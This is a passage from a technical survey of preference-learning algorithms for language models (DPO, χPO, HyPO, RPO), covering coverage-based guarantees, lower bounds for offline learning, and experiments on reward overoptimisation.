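Here $R$ is the largest possible reward, $V$ bounds the implied reward differences, and $|\Pi|$ is the size of the policy class, which must contain the optimal policy under the new penalty. The best $\beta$ depends on $C^{\pi^*}$. Setting $\beta$ from the amount of data alone gives a bound proportional to $C^{\pi^*}$ instead of its square root, and Huang and colleagues don't know how to find the best $\beta$ from data.

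The guarantee is useful for targets close to the reference model. A policy that draws 16 responses from the reference model and returns the best one is at most 16 times as likely as the reference model to give any particular response, so its $C^\pi$ is at most 16. For a policy that always writes the 53-token summary, $C^\pi$ is again about $10^{16}$, and χPO's guarantee is too weak to be useful. The bound also assumes Bradley-Terry labels, because covering a single policy isn't enough for such a guarantee in a preference game.

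### Limits for every offline method

Some of the difficulty arises whatever the algorithm. Foster and colleagues prove in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) that a learner may need about as many samples as its target policy's coverage constant just to find a good response. Their example has two responses, and the reference model, from which training starts, hardly ever produces the better one. The number of samples can grow exponentially in $1/\beta$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.05$, the target policy can multiply the reference model's odds of one response over another by up to $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. The limit also applies to online learners, because they too must begin by sampling from the reference model.

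Online and offline learners differ in how quickly they improve after that point. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, study learners that try to recover the policy $\pi^*$ that maximises $J_\beta$ under the true reward. Given $n$ labelled pairs from the starting model and $d$ possible responses, every offline method has a worst-case expected error of at least a constant times

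$$\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\hat\pi)\big] \;\gtrsim\; \min\left\{\frac{C}{n},\ \frac{1}{d^2}\right\}$$

The constant $C$ measures how badly a model at a given distance from the target can cover it. In the problems used for the proof, $C$ grows like $e^{\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the distance between the two models' parameters. At $\rho = 10$, $C$ is about 22,000, and an error of 0.01 requires around two million pairs, ignoring constant factors. If the responses come from another model, that model's coverage of the target matters instead.

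On-policy DPO avoids this rate by collecting new labels. In each round, the current model generates pairs of responses, a judge labels them, and DPO updates the model. Kim and colleagues prove that if the batches are large enough, each updated model covers the target better than the last, so the next batch is more informative. To reduce the error in the parameters to $\epsilon$, offline training needs at least on the order of $C/\epsilon^2$ labeled pairs, while on-policy DPO needs a total proportional to $C\log(1/\epsilon)$. Going from an error of 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the offline bound by 100 and the on-policy total by 2.

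The first batch still has to be about as large as $C$, so on-policy training doesn't make up for a very poor starting model. The theorem also assumes that the log probability ratios are linear in known features and that judges follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. In practice, the judge in these loops is often another AI system, and Kim and colleagues warn that training repeatedly on its labels can lead to overfitting. They also propose a sampler that chooses some of the responses using a statistical design computed before training. This sampler removes the dependence on $C$ and takes only two rounds.

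The lower bound doesn't contradict the guarantee for χPO. Kim and colleagues measure how closely a method reproduces the entire target distribution, whereas Huang and colleagues compare its average reward with that of a well-covered policy. A cautious method can do well by the second measure while missing good responses that are rare in the data.

### The reward game as an imitation loss

For language models, Liu and colleagues reduce a game like APPO's to DPO with one extra term. Their game compares the policy with a baseline $\pi_{\text{base}}$, such as the distribution of preferred responses in the data:

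$$\max_\pi \min_r \Big\{\eta\Big(\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}[r(x,a)] - \mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}[r(x,a)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big) + \mathcal L(r)\Big\}$$

where $\mathcal L(r)$ is the average negative log-likelihood of the labels. A small $\eta$ keeps the reward player close to the labels. The reduction has four steps:

1. Swap the order of the players, so that the reward player moves first and the policy player responds.
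2. For a fixed reward $r$, the best response is the policy $\pi_r$ from the derivation of DPO. The bracket then equals $\beta\log Z_r - \mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[r]$, averaged over prompts.
3. Write $r$ in terms of $\pi_r$. The two terms with $Z_r$ cancel, which leaves $-\beta\,\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[\log\pi_r(a\mid x)]$ and a constant.
4. Minimise over the language model directly instead of over reward functions.

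The result is a loss that Liu and colleagues call regularised preference optimisation (RPO):

$$\eta\beta\;\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[-\log\pi(a\mid x)\big] + \mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss for imitating the baseline's responses. Developers had already combined this loss with preference losses, and in the reduction it comes from the reward player's pessimism. In the example with one label, DPO alone did not determine the policy, but adding the loss for imitating response a puts all the probability on a.

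The guarantee for the game requires a reward class that contains the true reward and has known bounds. It also requires data that cover both the target and the baseline, as measured by FREEHAND's coefficient $C_r$ with the baseline as reference. With $N$ pairs and rewards between 0 and $R$, the loss is at most of order

$$\frac{(1+e^R)^2\,(C_r^2+1)\sqrt{\log(\mathcal N/\delta)} + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{tar}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sqrt N}$$

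where $\mathcal N$ again measures the size of the reward class and $\pi_{\text{tar}}$ is the target. The prescribed $\eta$ depends on the amount of data and the reward class but not on coverage, so the user avoids APPO's problem of setting a weight above an unknown constant. The price is a label count proportional to $C_r^4$, compared with $C_r^2$ for FREEHAND.

Swapping the players also requires the reward class to be compact and "convex-like". A class is convex-like if the average of any two reward functions in it is also in it. The policy class must include every distribution over the responses that the reference model can produce. Without convexity, the swap can change the answer completely, as an example from Huang and colleagues shows.

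Suppose the data consist of $n$ pairs of responses sampled from a reference model, which has four possible responses. It produces the first with probability 1/2, the second and third with probability $1/(2n)$ each, and the fourth the rest of the time. There are only two candidate reward functions. Both give 0.5 to the first response and 0 to the fourth, but one gives the second 1 and the third 0, and the other does the reverse. For large $n$, the data contain neither the second nor the third response about 13% of the time, and both candidates then fit equally well.

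In the original game, if the KL penalty is small, the policy player can get 0.5 under either candidate by choosing the first response, and no policy can guarantee more. After the swap, the reward player must commit to one candidate. Under each candidate some rare response is worth 1, so the reward player is indifferent between them. If it picks the wrong one, the policy player chooses a rare response whose true reward is 0. If the class contained the average of the two candidates, the reward player would choose that instead. The first three responses would then all be worth 0.5, and the KL term would keep the policy almost entirely on the first.

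Huang and colleagues report that DPO fails on this example with or without the imitation term, and conclude that the term isn't enough to prevent overoptimisation. The average of two neural networks is generally not a network of the same size, so the convexity assumption doesn't hold exactly for real models. A large network may be able to approximate the average well, but nobody has measured how much the mismatch matters. The rewards in Step 4 are also unbounded unless the model class bounds them, because $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ can become arbitrarily negative.

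### Experiments on overoptimisation

The published tests of these methods date mostly from 2024 and use models with at most about 8 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues trained the one-billion-parameter model Pythia-1B to summarise online posts from the standard TL;DR data set. GPT-4o judged whether each summary beat a baseline. The table gives the win rates in percent, averaged over three runs.

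| $\beta$ | Passes over the data | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8 | 56.5 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3 | 56.1 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0 | 48.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7 | 50.6 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4 | 52.8 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5 | 51.6 |

At the usual setting of $\beta=0.05$ and one pass, DPO and χPO are indistinguishable. DPO gets worse with further training, and at the smaller $\beta$ it collapses. This resembles the three-action calculation, where the KL version also failed at small $\beta$. χPO is less sensitive, but it still loses 8.5 points between one and four passes at $\beta=0.05$. Its best result is less than a point above DPO's best, so a user who can tune $\beta$ and stop training early gains little from χPO here, though an offline user may not be able to do either reliably.

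Song and colleagues tested whether controlling the KL divergence on new samples helps. Their hybrid method, HyPO, adds a KL penalty to the DPO loss and estimates the penalty from responses that the current model generates during training. HyPO needs no new labels or reward model. On the same summarisation task, judged by GPT-4, it raised the win rate from DPO's 42.2% to 46.4% with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and from 44.4% to 50.5% with a 2.8-billion-parameter one. The divergence from the reference model fell from 45 to 27 with the smaller model and from 69 to 49 with the larger one. The DPO policies had therefore moved much further from the reference model than their objective was meant to allow. Song and colleagues note that PPO, a common algorithm for the second stage of RLHF, still has higher published win rates on this task.

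They also trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of single-turn requests, the win rate adjusted for response length was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, which tests two-turn conversations, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

The evidence for the imitation term is weaker. Liu and colleagues trained two models of about 7 billion parameters, one based on Mistral and one on Gemma. GPT-4 rated RPO's responses above DPO's in 56% and 54% of comparisons. Each figure comes from only 150 comparisons, so the standard error is about 4 percentage points and neither result is clearly different from 50%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for Mistral, but only from 15.4% to 15.5% for Gemma.

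Liu and colleagues also found that DPO made the preferred responses in the data steadily less likely during training, and that RPO greatly reduced this effect. They treat the decline as a symptom of overoptimisation. But RPO's imitation term directly rewards making those responses more likely, so it would reduce the decline whether or not the model improved.

A decline in the preferred response's probability can be desirable, as Song and colleagues point out. Suppose a reference model gives three responses equal probability, and known features imply that the first beats the second by as much as the second beats the third. The data compare only the second with the third. If training on these labels makes the second response $e$ times as likely as the third, the first becomes $e$ times as likely as the second, and the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. The preferred response has fallen from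 33% to 24% because DPO has correctly moved probability to a better response that the data never included. In the four-response example, the same kind of extrapolation moves probability to a bad response. A user can't tell the two cases apart from the probabilities of recorded responses, and so has to judge new ones.

In 2026 experiments by Kim and colleagues, on-policy DPO, which collects new labels during training, did better than training on a fixed data set and kept improving from round to round. So did methods that learn from numerical reward differences instead of binary preferences, but some existing methods got worse after several rounds. The on-policy methods receive new labels as well as new responses, whereas HyPO's gains came from new responses alone. The on-policy methods' advantage therefore doesn't indicate how much better an offline algorithm could do with the original labels.
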